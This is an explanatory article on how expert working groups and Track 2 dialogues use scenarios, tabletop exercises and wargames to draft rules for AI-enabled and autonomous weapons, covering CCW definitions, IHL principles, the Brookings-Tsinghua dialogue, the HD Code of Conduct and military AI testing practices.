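# How expert working groups use simulated military scenarios to develop rules for AI weapons

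## What is a simulation working group, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A simulation working group is a small group of experts, typically military officers, diplomats, lawyers and engineers, who work through imagined military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and draft rules based on what they find. The members often come from rival states. They take a scenario, such as a drone attack on a supply convoy, ask what each side would do, and look for the point where a rule could have prevented an unlawful strike or an unwanted escalation. These groups are often called dialogues, consultations or workshops.

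Expert working groups operate alongside a slower official process. The main diplomatic forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* says that 128 countries have ratified the convention and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The parties held three expert meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts that has reconvened yearly, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its delegates negotiate a "rolling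 text", a draft that changes from session to session. In November 2026, their governments extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules.

### Weapons, autonomous weapons and advisory software

An AI-enabled weapon relies on AI for at least one function, such as recognising targets or steering. For example, a pilot might choose a vehicle and steer an attack drone towards it. If jamming cuts the radio link, image-recognition software on board can keep the drone on that vehicle for the final stretch. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses this use as "last mile targeting". The AI matters a good deal to whether the drone hits, but a person chose the target.

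No human picks the particular target of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) characterises such a system as one or more weapons functionally integrated with technological components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. Under this wording, a system still counts if a human set the parameters of the target, or if it can be used without killing anyone, for instance to destroy equipment. Delegates could still change the wording, including to exclude certain types of system.

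The Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, shows why those additions matter. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures, dives on a match, and aborts if the radar stops emitting. People compiled the library and set how close a match must be, and the Harpy attacks a radar, but neither fact excludes it from the category under the December wording. Matching a signal against a library does not necessarily require machine learning, which is consistent with Anews's caution that not all autonomous weapons rely on AI.

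A decision-support system gives commanders assessments or recommendations but applies no force itself. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors and social media posts. Its image-recognition models detect and track objects such as vehicles, and users can set rules that trigger an alert. Wood and colleagues take part of this description from Palantir's own claims and warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny. They also list the common worry that people tend to accept what such software suggests, known as automation bias, so a human may formally make every decision but contribute little to it.

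The categories overlap. Sari's other example, the SPICE-250 from the Israeli company Rafael, has a mode that learns the features of target types before a strike and then matches them against what the weapon's seeker detects. In that mode it is an AI-enabled weapon and, where it picks the object it hits, also an autonomous one. Governments have also disagreed about where the boundary lies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found in March that international forums had no agreed definition, while the US military's directive refers to systems that "select and engage" targets. The CCW group dropped the verb "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. The extra verb could matter because people always do some of the identifying before launch, if only by writing the target profile, and a state might cite that small contribution to argue that its weapon falls outside the category.

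### Where the agreed principles run out

States do agree on a good deal. They accept that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons. Three of its principles come up in nearly every discussion, and Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, a 2026 collection from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), set out the standard definitions:

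- Distinction: the parties to a conflict must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the combatants and the military objectives.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions in attack: those who conduct operations must take constant care to spare civilians, and all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to them.

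States also broadly accept that people should keep control. The December draft calls this "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An officer about to launch a weapon has to decide whether the launch meets that standard.

The template in the same compendium describes a convoy near a canal bridge, with military cargo trucks that resemble commercial freight trucks and civilian vehicles mixed in. Suppose two officers from allied armies are both ordered to stop this convoy, and each has an autonomous weapon that can recognise the enemy's trucks by their shape. The first officer loads a profile of the truck, confines the weapon to one stretch of road for half an hour, caps the number of strikes and launches. In her view she has exercised judgement and control, because she chose the target type and the limits and will answer for the result. The second officer refuses to launch because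 nobody has looked at any particular truck, a grocery lorry might fit the profile, and he cannot vouch beforehand for every strike the weapon might make. He waits until an analyst can confirm each vehicle, although he may lose the convoy, and he can cite the same phrase as the first officer to support his decision.

Their disagreement concerns a duty in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, which obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, breaks that duty into four parts: gather information about the target, assess how reliable it is, classify the target in law, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one so classified. The first officer classified army trucks as a category before launch and left the weapon to confirm each individual truck. In Sari's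 illustration, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether an object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

The draft does not settle whether an officer may delegate that last step. It calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which Sari says can be read in two ways. It could mean that a human must answer for the assessment, though a machine may carry out parts of it, or that only humans may make it. He defends the first reading because a weapon that selects its own target can only complete the confirmation after launch. A rule that reserved every legal determination to people would therefore outlaw all such weapons, including those the delegates mean to permit under conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with IHL, takes the stricter view.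 According to Sari, it wants users to satisfy themselves at activation that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation. Because that test is hard to meet, the ICRC proposes tight limits on where, when and against what anyone may use such weapons.

Governments disagree in much the same way. Russia told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's 2026 review conference that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that it understood one paragraph of the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, a position the first officer could also take.

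States may be right not to rush to fill the gap. Sari expects the phrase about human judgement and control to stay undefined, leaving individual states to work out the detail. He thinks a shallow definition would be worse than none because it could skew what states write later. Persi Paoli and colleagues see more room for states to work together. Drawing on consultations that UNIDIR held in 2024 and 2025, they report that many disputes about autonomous weapons are old disputes about IHL in a sharper form, and that states which cannot yet agree on a single interpretation are still interested in concrete measures to secure compliance. They also call scenario-based exercises an effective way to find such measures. UNIDIR promotes the method, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sensible enough. Two lawyers who cannot agree on what "control" means may still agree that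 nobody should send a particular weapon after a particular convoy in poor visibility.

### Tracks, and kinds of exercise

Diplomats classify talks by whether the participants can speak for their governments. Track 1 talks, such as those of the CCW expert group, are official, and a delegate's words count as the position of a state. In Track 2 talks, such as the dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019, experts meet in a personal capacity and may report back to officials afterwards. A simulation working group can be part of either track, though it has more freedom to experiment in Track 2.

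What the members actually do with a scenario varies, and the word "simulation" covers several different activities.

A scenario is only a description of actors, systems, events and a decision to make, and a lawyer can analyse one alone. Each scenario in UNIDIR's compendium has a narrative, a mission and its targets, several options for using an autonomous weapon, and variables, such as the reliability of intelligence, that users can set as favourable, adverse or uncertain. The compendium deliberately omits national doctrine and particular weapon models so that each state can add its own.

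In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes the convoy, participants explain what they would do, and the facilitator then adds a complication, such as cloud interrupting the drone feed. The discussion can change people's minds, but it need not change how the scenario unfolds. In a wargame, one team orders the strike, another commands the army that owns the convoy, and each side's choices shape the situation the other faces next. Someone therefore has to decide the result of each move, such as whether the strike hit a grocery lorry and whether the other side learned of it. This is called adjudication, and it may rely on fixed rules, dice, an umpire's judgement or some mixture of them.

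A computer simulation calculates outcomes from a model and may involve no human decisions while it runs. An engineer could simulate the convoy attack ten thousand times with different traffic and count how often the weapon mistakes freight for military supplies. Wargame organisers sometimes use such a program to adjudicate moves. Engineers also use simulations to test weapons, and the CCW delegates meant this use when they wrote "realistic simulations" into their draft. A count of false matches depends on how well the model represents the weapon and the road, and it doesn't show how a frightened commander would respond to a false match. A group needs people making decisions under some pressure to study that response.

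### Four kinds of rule

A group that has worked through the convoy case could try to write several different things.

The group could limit the weapons themselves, with rules that apply whatever the occasion. The December draft, for example, prohibits any use of inherently indiscriminate LAWS and calls on states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer systems that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. If the group concluded that no setting of the truck-recognising weapon could keep it from attacking civilian traffic, it would consider this kind of rule.

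More often the problem is the circumstances in which a weapon is used, and limits on use fit better. The GGE on LAWS listed restrictions on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, and proposed confining such systems to a defined perimeter and to military objects. A rule of this kind could settle much of the two officers' disagreement, for instance by allowing the weapon on the road only while observers can establish that no civilian vehicles are using it. Many delegations want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. This "two-tier approach" has gained support in the CCW talks but has no formal status there.

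Test and evaluation standards cover what people must know about a system before they rely on it and while they use it. The draft calls for tests under realistic conditions, and for a new legal review when a modification significantly affects how a system finds and attacks targets. It doesn't set a pass mark, but a working group might try to set one by asking how many misidentified lorries would have made the first officer's decision indefensible.

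Confidence-building measures are meant to make a state's intentions easier to read without restricting its weapons or their use. Examples include notifications, hotlines, data exchanges and the voluntary exchange of legal-review practices that the CCW delegates encourage. These measures address inadvertent escalation, a rise in the level of conflict that no side intended. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) lists miscalculation and unintended escalation among the security risks of military AI, particularly where it speeds up decisions. It recommends that states develop confidence-building measures alongside voluntary norms and testing protocols. For instance, a promise to announce exercises with unmanned vessels might keep a neighbour from mistaking an exercise for an attack.

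### Why let unofficial experts go first?

The most obvious attraction is deniability. A retired officer can suggest a limit on his own country's weapons as a personal opinion, while a diplomat who did so would make a concession, or appear to. In the glossary that Brookings (2024) published, the American participants in the Tsinghua dialogue say that none of their definitions is official or authoritative and that official policy will supersede them. A government can study such a draft, adopt part of it, or disown all of it.

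Trying a rule unofficially also takes little time. The CCW group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, and held numerous informal consultations, to reach a text that every delegation could accept, according to its chair in the United Nations transcript. A dozen experts can play through a proposed rule in an afternoon and, if it fails, rewrite it the next morning. They can do this without any state having to abandon an official position.

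Closed sessions also make it easier to speak candidly. An officer can admit that his side would probably have misread a signal, or that operators would ignore a particular safeguard under fire. UNIDIR's scenarios use invented countries, with the main adversaries called Alpha and Beta, so participants can compare how they would apply the law without disclosing sensitive capabilities or accusing anyone present. For international sessions, Persi Paoli and colleagues encourage states to indicate whether a view reflects national policy, a hypothetical analysis or exploratory reasoning. But because the sessions are private, outsiders may be unable to check how a group reached its conclusions, and officials who did not attend have only the participants' word that a rule held up in the game.

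## Who has run such groups, and what did they write?

Outsiders know these groups mainly through what their members later published: glossaries, a draft code of conduct, a list of testing practices and a short summary of two scenarios. Much of this comes from a few institutions. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, has co-hosted one series of talks with Americans and another with Europeans. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a conflict-mediation organisation in Geneva, co-hosted the European series and convened a consultation among Chinese, American and other experts.

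### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

People from Brookings proposed a dialogue with CISS on AI and national security around the time of a forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalls in *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public Brookings webinar, that they put the idea to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chairs CISS. The first meeting took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the project at Brookings, says in the same transcript that talk of an AI arms race was common at the time and that the two governments hardly communicated on the subject. He and his colleagues feared that each side would misread the other's military programmes and drift into a conflict that neither wanted. They began with only two countries because, he says, norms against the spread of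 nuclear weapons had also started bilaterally before other countries adopted them.

Each of the first three meetings lasted a day. The teams met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online that October. They kept the discussions confidential until December 2020, when Fu and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, described them in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), a pair of essays. Allen lists four areas that the teams worked on:

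- Off-limits targets: whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack, and whether states should keep them out of certain places altogether, in "AI-free zones".
- Proportionality and human oversight: how states might use both to avoid unintended escalation.
- Off-limits data: what data engineers may use to train such weapons, and whether states should agree not to corrupt each other's training data so that a system takes civilian targets for military ones.
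- International norm-building: what part the United States and China should play in it.

The teams' answers were more conventional than the questions. Both teams affirmed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular distinction and proportionality, that the weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that the dialogue should continue. States in the CCW talks accept the first two points in much the same words. Allen also reports that both teams worried that machine-learning systems fail in ways people do not expect or understand. They therefore wanted more research into explainable AI and more testing and evaluation.

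The Chinese team made a more concrete proposal to grade weapons by autonomy, for example on five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. States could then agree, say, that a human must approve each strike by any weapon above the third level. But Fu's essay names the levels without giving criteria for telling them apart. The Harpy, which picks out a radar by itself after launch, could be classed as highly or fully automated, depending on how much weight one gives to the people who compiled its library of signatures. CCW delegates have had much the same trouble with the verb "identify".

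Fu also writes that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". It is unclear whether the Americans agreed, and Allen's list of common ground contains nothing like it. Taken literally, this might ban all such software, since it is hard to see how a program could be cognizant of responsibility. Perhaps the Chinese experts meant something narrower that the translation does not convey.

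Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense who leads the American delegation, says in the webinar that the lack of shared definitions had kept the two sides from understanding each other precisely. A terminology working group took up the problem, and at the ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including "lethality", "autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomy and automation". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they chose to compare the definitions their own governments' agencies had already published rather than look for minimal definitions both sides could accept.

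The result, in August 2024, was two parallel glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the dialogue, later called them a "common glossary", which overstates how much the two sides agreed. The parallel definitions are useful when, for example, a Chinese diplomat supports a ban on "autonomous weapons". An American reader can look up what Chinese experts mean by the term before deciding whether the two countries want the same thing. The work is also slow, and R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies".

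Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that by June 2026 the two institutions had held 14 rounds and each side had issued three reports on terminology. Members of both delegations also contributed to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection that Brookings published. The experts had agreed among themselves that humans must keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024.

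Participants describe mixed progress. Xiao told the webinar that the project had met its original aim of building understanding and trust "among our experts", but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, says in the Brookings conversation from Geneva that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing and others made sharp progress. Understanding among the experts who attended those 14 rounds is an achievement, but a narrower one than a rule that either military would follow.

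### The draft Code of Conduct

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) produced its draft Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems after two years of consultation, in person and online, among delegations from China, the United States, and Europe and Latin America. The participants were academics and former officials with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, law and weapons design, and some had attended the CCW expert group. *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* describes the purpose as finding out whether such people could agree on principles and limitations for weapons with significant AI components. HD hoped that a discreet process would let them set aside their countries' public positions and find common ground before the weapons became too common to limit in practice.

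The release notice from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, lists none of the Code's restrictions. According to the notice, the experts agreed that "considering" restrictions such as those in the Code could make the systems safer and reduce the chance of accidental use or escalation. An expert could agree with that and still oppose any particular restriction, so the statement is little evidence of whether the three delegations would have advised their governments to adopt the draft as it stood.

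DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) probably describes the same process, although the article does not name HD. Its main source is Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. When he joined the talks around 2020, the American and Chinese participants were working on shared definitions and on a voluntary code of conduct for their militaries' use of autonomous weapons. Shanahan recalls that the two sides were "talking past each other" for some time because the Chinese understood lethal autonomous weapons differently. A Chinese participant might use a word that translates as "platform" where an American would say "system". The differences became clear only once both sides wrote down their definitions.

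That detail matters for any code because a limit on "platforms" might cover an aircraft but not the software that selects its targets, while a limit on "systems" could cover both. Two delegations could approve the same sentence but understand their obligations differently.

The American team in these unofficial talks also kept in touch with officials, according to DefenseScoop. Before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the team discussed its plans with Pentagon staff from the policy and emerging-technology offices, and it intended to report back afterwards. By then the participants had moved on from the code to testing, and the Americans hoped to finalise a set of proposed standards at the meeting.

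### The testing practices of December 2024

A list of testing standards appeared at the end of that year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a summary. Its *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) credits American, Indian, European and Chinese experts who had held discussions and revised drafts for nearly two years. Russians had also taken part in earlier meetings. The timing and subject fit the process DefenseScoop described, but neither publication mentions the other, so the connection is an inference.

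The experts explain why they thought AI needed its own testing rules. Engineers can test a conventional missile's guidance software, freeze it and field it. But they may frequently update a system that learns from data, and some systems keep learning in the field, so the version in use may differ from the version that passed the test. An enemy can also attack the data or the model. A weapon that reliably recognises trucks on a test range might fail against trucks painted to fool it.

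The full list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), contains 22 practices, lettered A to V. Ten concern design and development, five concern deployment, and seven concern standards, incidents and confidence-building. None sets a numerical threshold, but several are specific enough for an inspector with access to the right documents to check.

| Practice | What an inspector could look for | What the text leaves open |
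|---|---|---|
| D: test before and after deployment, and before each redeployment to a different operational environment | Dated test records to compare with deployment dates | How different an environment has to be |
| F: specify when testers will use simulation and how they will validate it | A test plan that gives the required fidelity for each system | How much fidelity is enough |
| I: keep critical errors in systems with generative AI within "negligible limits" | A written limit and test results to compare with it | The size of the limit |
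| L: set out how to find and fix hazards before use in a new operational context | A written process, with conditions for updating models and roles for tactical units | What counts as a significant change in the operational environment |
| M: have "red teams" attack the design before deployment | A red team's findings and a record of repairs | How independent the team must be |
| T: publish parts of the state's approach to testing | Public doctrine, documentation standards and criteria for judging accidents | What a state may withhold on security grounds |

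Practice D is probably the most useful to an inspector, who could check compliance without judging how well the weapon works. If an army tests its truck-recognising weapon in a temperate farming region and later sends it to a desert, the practice requires the army to test it again before using it there. A missing test report would show that it had not. The army could still argue that the desert was not a "different operational environment", but that would be hard to defend because the roads, light and traffic would all have changed.

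Practice I covers systems built on generative AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Unusually, it requires developers to put a number on "negligible", although the experts did not set one themselves. The word could mean one serious error in a thousand recommendations or one in a million. Once a developer writes down its figure, a commander or a legal adviser can ask why it chose that one.

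Agreeing on a common figure would have been hard. A former US official told DefenseScoop about a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official suggested a 75% safety level. The Americans asked whether he could accept a one-in-four risk of an accident. He replied by asking what would be lost, perhaps one dead American. The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking, but remembered the exchange as contentious. The group would also have to say which failures it was counting, because a 25% failure rate could mean that a drone sometimes returns to base without finding anything, or that it sometimes kills a pilot.

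Other practices use strong wording that is hard to test. Under Practice H, weapons and critical decision-support systems should remain under "complete control", with human commanders and operators responsible for targeting decisions. Testers should also determine how far operators can supervise the system in operational conditions. They could do this by feeding the system false targets and measuring how often the operator notices in time to stop an attack, but the text gives no way to decide whether catching nine out of ten, for example, would count as complete control. Practice A, which calls for test data from conditions "as close as possible" to real operations, has a similar problem, because testers could attribute any shortfall to the limits of what was possible. Its requirement for records of where data came from and who handled it is easier to check.

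The wording softens towards the end. Five of the seven practices on standards, incidents and confidence-building are for governments to "consider" something, including whether any of the list should become legally or politically binding. Under the final practice, states should follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience with these systems. The principle means caution, pause and review when the effects of a new product are disputed or unknown. The practice does not specify how long a pause should last or what evidence would end it.

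Practice S, a soft provision on accidents, invites governments to set standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" with military AI. The standards might cover which incidents call for an investigation, how investigators get access to classified information, what repairs must follow, and how much the state should disclose. The former official told DefenseScoop that this part of the guidelines could make weapons safer in practice, but doubted that China would ever let the US National Transportation Safety Board examine one of its accidents, or that the United States would let Chinese investigators examine one of its own. The published text leaves open whether an investigation should take place "within or beyond national jurisdiction".

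For most of the list, then, only the state's own testers, lawyers and auditors could check compliance. The rules could still be useful within the state. For example, an officer who has to sign for a weapon may welcome a rule that entitles her to see the red team's report. That rule is much less useful to a rival government, which cannot see the report or know whether it exists. Practice T comes closest to helping outsiders, because anyone can check whether a state has published its doctrine and testing criteria, although the state may still ignore them.

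The CNAS summary shortens many of the practices and omits some of their most specific wording, which makes the document seem vaguer than it is. The summary of practice I includes a call for "special attention" to language models but leaves out the requirement to specify error limits. The summary of practice H keeps the teamwork between humans and machines but omits complete control.

### The China-Europe dialogues

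The European series gave scenarios a more central role. CISS and HD held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, with participants from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities. Tsinghua CISS's summary, *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026), describes how the experts first sorted the risks into categories, then analysed particular cases, and then discussed measures to build confidence.

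The experts used two scenarios. In the first, set at sea, decision-support software misidentified civilian vessels. The experts discussed gaps and biases in the training data and the problem of automated decisions. They also noticed that agencies and countries had no standard way to communicate after such an incident. A navy that fires on a fishing boat because of a bad software recommendation may want to explain itself quickly, but the explanation won't help much if the other side doesn't know who will call or whether to believe them.

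The second scenario concerned an AI-enabled weapon in a land conflict. The experts tried to work out who should answer for unintended harm: the people responsible for the algorithm, the operator, or those who oversaw the decision. They also separated problems that better technical design could fix from those that required forces to use the weapon differently. For example, a weapon that recognises trucks needs better engineering if it confuses two silhouettes. If it can tell them apart only in daylight and a commander launches it at night, the army needs a rule about night launches. Without this distinction, a working group can easily write the wrong kind of rule for the failure it has just seen.

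The recommendations follow from the scenarios but are general. The participants favoured a phased approach that would deal first with technical problems such as bias and unreliability, and would improve information exchange so that states could respond to incidents in time. They also recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave room for human judgement. These are sensible answers to the maritime case, but a naval officer could not put them into a standing order without much more work. Tsinghua CISS calls the proposals concrete, yet the summary contains no draft notification, no list of incidents that would trigger a call, and no minimum time for human review.

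According to the summary, the experts consistently agreed on only two core points: the risks are urgent, and the dialogue should continue. They also acknowledged that the two sides had different priorities. They suggested inviting people from defence and foreign-policy institutions as observers so that future results would better meet governments' needs. CISS already carries out research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. This gives its work a route to officials, but it is also a reason not to treat its experts as wholly independent of them.

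### What the groups disclose about their exercises

The China-Europe summary at least identifies its scenarios, but it does not record what the participants knew at each stage, what choices they had or whether those choices changed what happened next. This makes it hard to tell whether they played out the scenarios or only discussed them. In the previous section's terms, "scenario-based discussions" sounds more like a tabletop exercise or a case analysis than a wargame.

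The other groups have disclosed less. Fu and Allen describe topics and points of agreement, but no played scenario. HD's notices about the Code describe who took part and why, and the CNAS summary refers to "discussion and revision". A commentary on China-US Focus says that past expert exchanges between the two countries simulated AI-related conflicts and calls this especially valuable, but does not name the exchanges. The best public glimpse of a simulation is the former official's story in DefenseScoop about an accident between "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", which the official, an anonymous participant, told a journalist years after the series began. If that series did produce the Code and the testing practices, simulation contributed to both texts, though their public descriptions do not mention it.

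An American workshop is better documented, largely because one of its funders, Founders Pledge, described it in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. CNAS held the workshop in Washington shortly after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Founders Pledge had given CNAS $100,000 to study confidence-building measures for such systems, and a fund run by the German organisation Effektiv Spenden gave another $100,000 to test the ideas in a workshop. The participants included current and former US policymakers, military officers, diplomats, academics and AI experts from leading companies. Some had recently taken part in a Track 2 dialogue with China and told the others what they thought Chinese counterparts would accept.

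CNAS sent them a draft paper beforehand, so they had specific proposals to criticize. One was a "shoot second" declaration, in which a state would promise that its armed autonomous systems would return fire but never fire first. Others included a hotline, areas where both sides would restrict autonomous systems, and signals or markings to show how autonomous a vessel was. The draft treated remotely piloted and autonomous craft together because they differ in software, which a rival cannot verify from a distance. It also reviewed existing agreements clause by clause. A 2014 memorandum between the United States and China on military encounters defines a military vessel by referring to other documents, and according to the Founders Pledge attendee, the definition seems to exclude uncrewed vessels. If so, when a drone boat and a destroyer met, the agreed rules would cover only the destroyer.

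Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ran the exercise that followed. She set it in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems in the area. She divided the participants into groups and asked each to imagine how the crisis would develop, depending on which confidence-building measures the two countries already had in place. The design is valuable because it lets participants compare how a crisis unfolds with and without a given measure. If a hotline makes little difference, for example, it may not be worth negotiating.

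Founders Pledge reports that the exercise "uncovered several areas for improvement" in the draft, but does not name them or say how the groups' answers differed. The participants listed were mostly from the American side of the imagined crisis. They could find flaws in the proposal's wording and guess how Chinese commanders would treat it, but no one in the account was there to correct those guesses.

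CNAS also planned a working group with a wider membership, bringing together technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to investigate confidence-building measures for military AI over 18 months. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $101,187 for the group. Searches found no public record of any work by a body called the Working Group on AI Scenarios.

Confidentiality explains only part of the silence. The CNAS workshop met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear as long as they do not reveal who said it, and a funder could still publish the setting, the date and the question put to the players. Researchers who write scenarios for legal analysis disclose even more, as they have no officers from rival states to protect. UNIDIR (2026) published its whole compendium, and Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to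 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, devotes a section to using scenarios to find limits on such weapons. A closed group could still release its starting scenario, the rule it tried and the point at which the rule failed, while withholding participants' names and what each country's representatives said.

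## How does a played scenario become a rule?

The full procedure has eight steps. A group chooses a scenario, assigns roles, introduces events, records what the players decide, adjudicates the results, holds a debrief, drafts a rule, and plays the scenario again with the rule in force.

The convoy near the canal bridge can show what each step adds. Suppose one player commands the army that launches the truck-recognising weapon, and another commands the army that owns the convoy. After the launch, the facilitator announces that a grocery lorry has joined the road and that cloud has blocked the observers' view. The first player leaves the weapon flying because she expects the cloud to pass. A note-taker writes down what she knew, what she chose and why. The umpire rules that the weapon hits the lorry. In the debrief, the players look for the last moment when a rule would have changed the result.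 They draft a rule that the weapon may attack only while observers can see the road, and that the crew must call it off if the observers lose sight of it.

They then play the same half-hour again. The second player now knows about the rule, so he covers the road with smoke and drives his trucks through. The first player calls off the weapon, and the convoy escapes. The rule may still be a good one, but the group has learned that it gives the defender an easy way to stop the attack, and it will have to ask whether an army would accept that. The debrief was unlikely to reveal this, because the second player had no reason to use smoke until the rule existed.

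Three exercises are publicly documented in enough detail to compare with this procedure: the roleplay about "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", the workshop that CNAS held in Washington in 2023, and a game for students that de Nooijer and Stolk describe in *REAIM War Game*. They designed the game for the 2023 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), at the request of the Dutch foreign and defence ministries. It was meant to teach players what military AI can and cannot do rather than to produce a rule, but its rulebook explains adjudication in unusual detail.

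| Step | Green-Land and Blue-Land | CNAS workshop | REAIM game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a scenario | A weapon kills a foreign pilot | A South China Sea crisis in 2030 | Rival states, companies and armed groups compete |
| Assign roles | Two invented countries | Groups with different safety measures in place | Factions with hidden objectives |
| Introduce events | The killing | Chinese live-fire exercises and an American deployment | Updates from the facilitator each turn |
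| Record decisions | Unknown | Results written up for a report | Written orders, for cyberspace only |
| Adjudicate | Unknown | Groups imagined how the crisis would develop | Arguments, then a die |
| Debrief | Players agreed that nobody would believe the explanation | Lessons for the draft measures | Yes |
| Draft a rule | Testing standards, later | Before play | No |
| Replay with the rule | Unknown | In part, by comparing groups | No |

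### Choosing what to play

A group has time for only a few scenarios, and the ones it chooses limit the rules it is likely to write. Experts who play only missile accidents will have little to propose about jammed satellites. Melanie Sisson, an American member of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, has suggested a way to decide which dangers deserve attention first.

She divides a crisis involving military AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Something goes wrong or a government makes a provocative decision, a military platform acts, the action does harm, and the injured state responds. It may try to contain the damage, confront the military it holds responsible, or retaliate. If it responds with AI-enabled platforms, they can also fail and restart the sequence.

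Sisson lists seven possible initiators. Three are technical:

- an error in the AI model that engineers can identify;
- an error they cannot identify, because the model is a "black box" or is itself malicious;
- a signal distorted by natural causes, including conditions in space.

The other four come from how governments use the technology. A state may disrupt a system's function, for example by corrupting or flooding its data, or destroy that function with a cyberattack or physical weapon. Either act may be intentional, or it may be accidental or unauthorised.

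Two governments could rank these initiators, and the responses to them, by risk, volume, or time. Sisson defines risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects, and volume as the number of foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of platform might cause a crisis. Ranking by time would put the technologies closest to military use first. The governments could also give extra weight to harm to civilians under any of these methods.

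The methods can lead to different priorities. Suppose a group is comparing two cases. In one, faulty software in a missile-warning system reports an attack that isn't happening. In the other, a drone boat accidentally jams another navy's navigation. A group concerned mainly with seriousness would start with the missile warning. A group that counted scenarios might start with the boat, since it is easy to think of many places where boats could meet. A group that started with equipment already at sea might do the same. Ranking by risk would require a probability for each case, and Sisson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate one. Counting can be skewed by who takes part, since naval officers will probably think of more naval scenarios than cyber specialists will.

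Sisson wants the two governments to agree on a method before they argue about particular rules. She does not claim that one method will prevent more crises than another. Agreeing on a method first seems reasonable, although each government could favour the one that puts its rival's weapons at the top of the list.

Sun Chenghao, one of two Chinese experts who replied to her, would combine the methods. He agrees that there is too little data on real failures of military AI to calculate the probabilities. He considers technological maturity the most practical basis for ranking, but warns that it could miss an immature technology that suddenly comes into use. He would therefore deal with mature applications first and keep watching the others.

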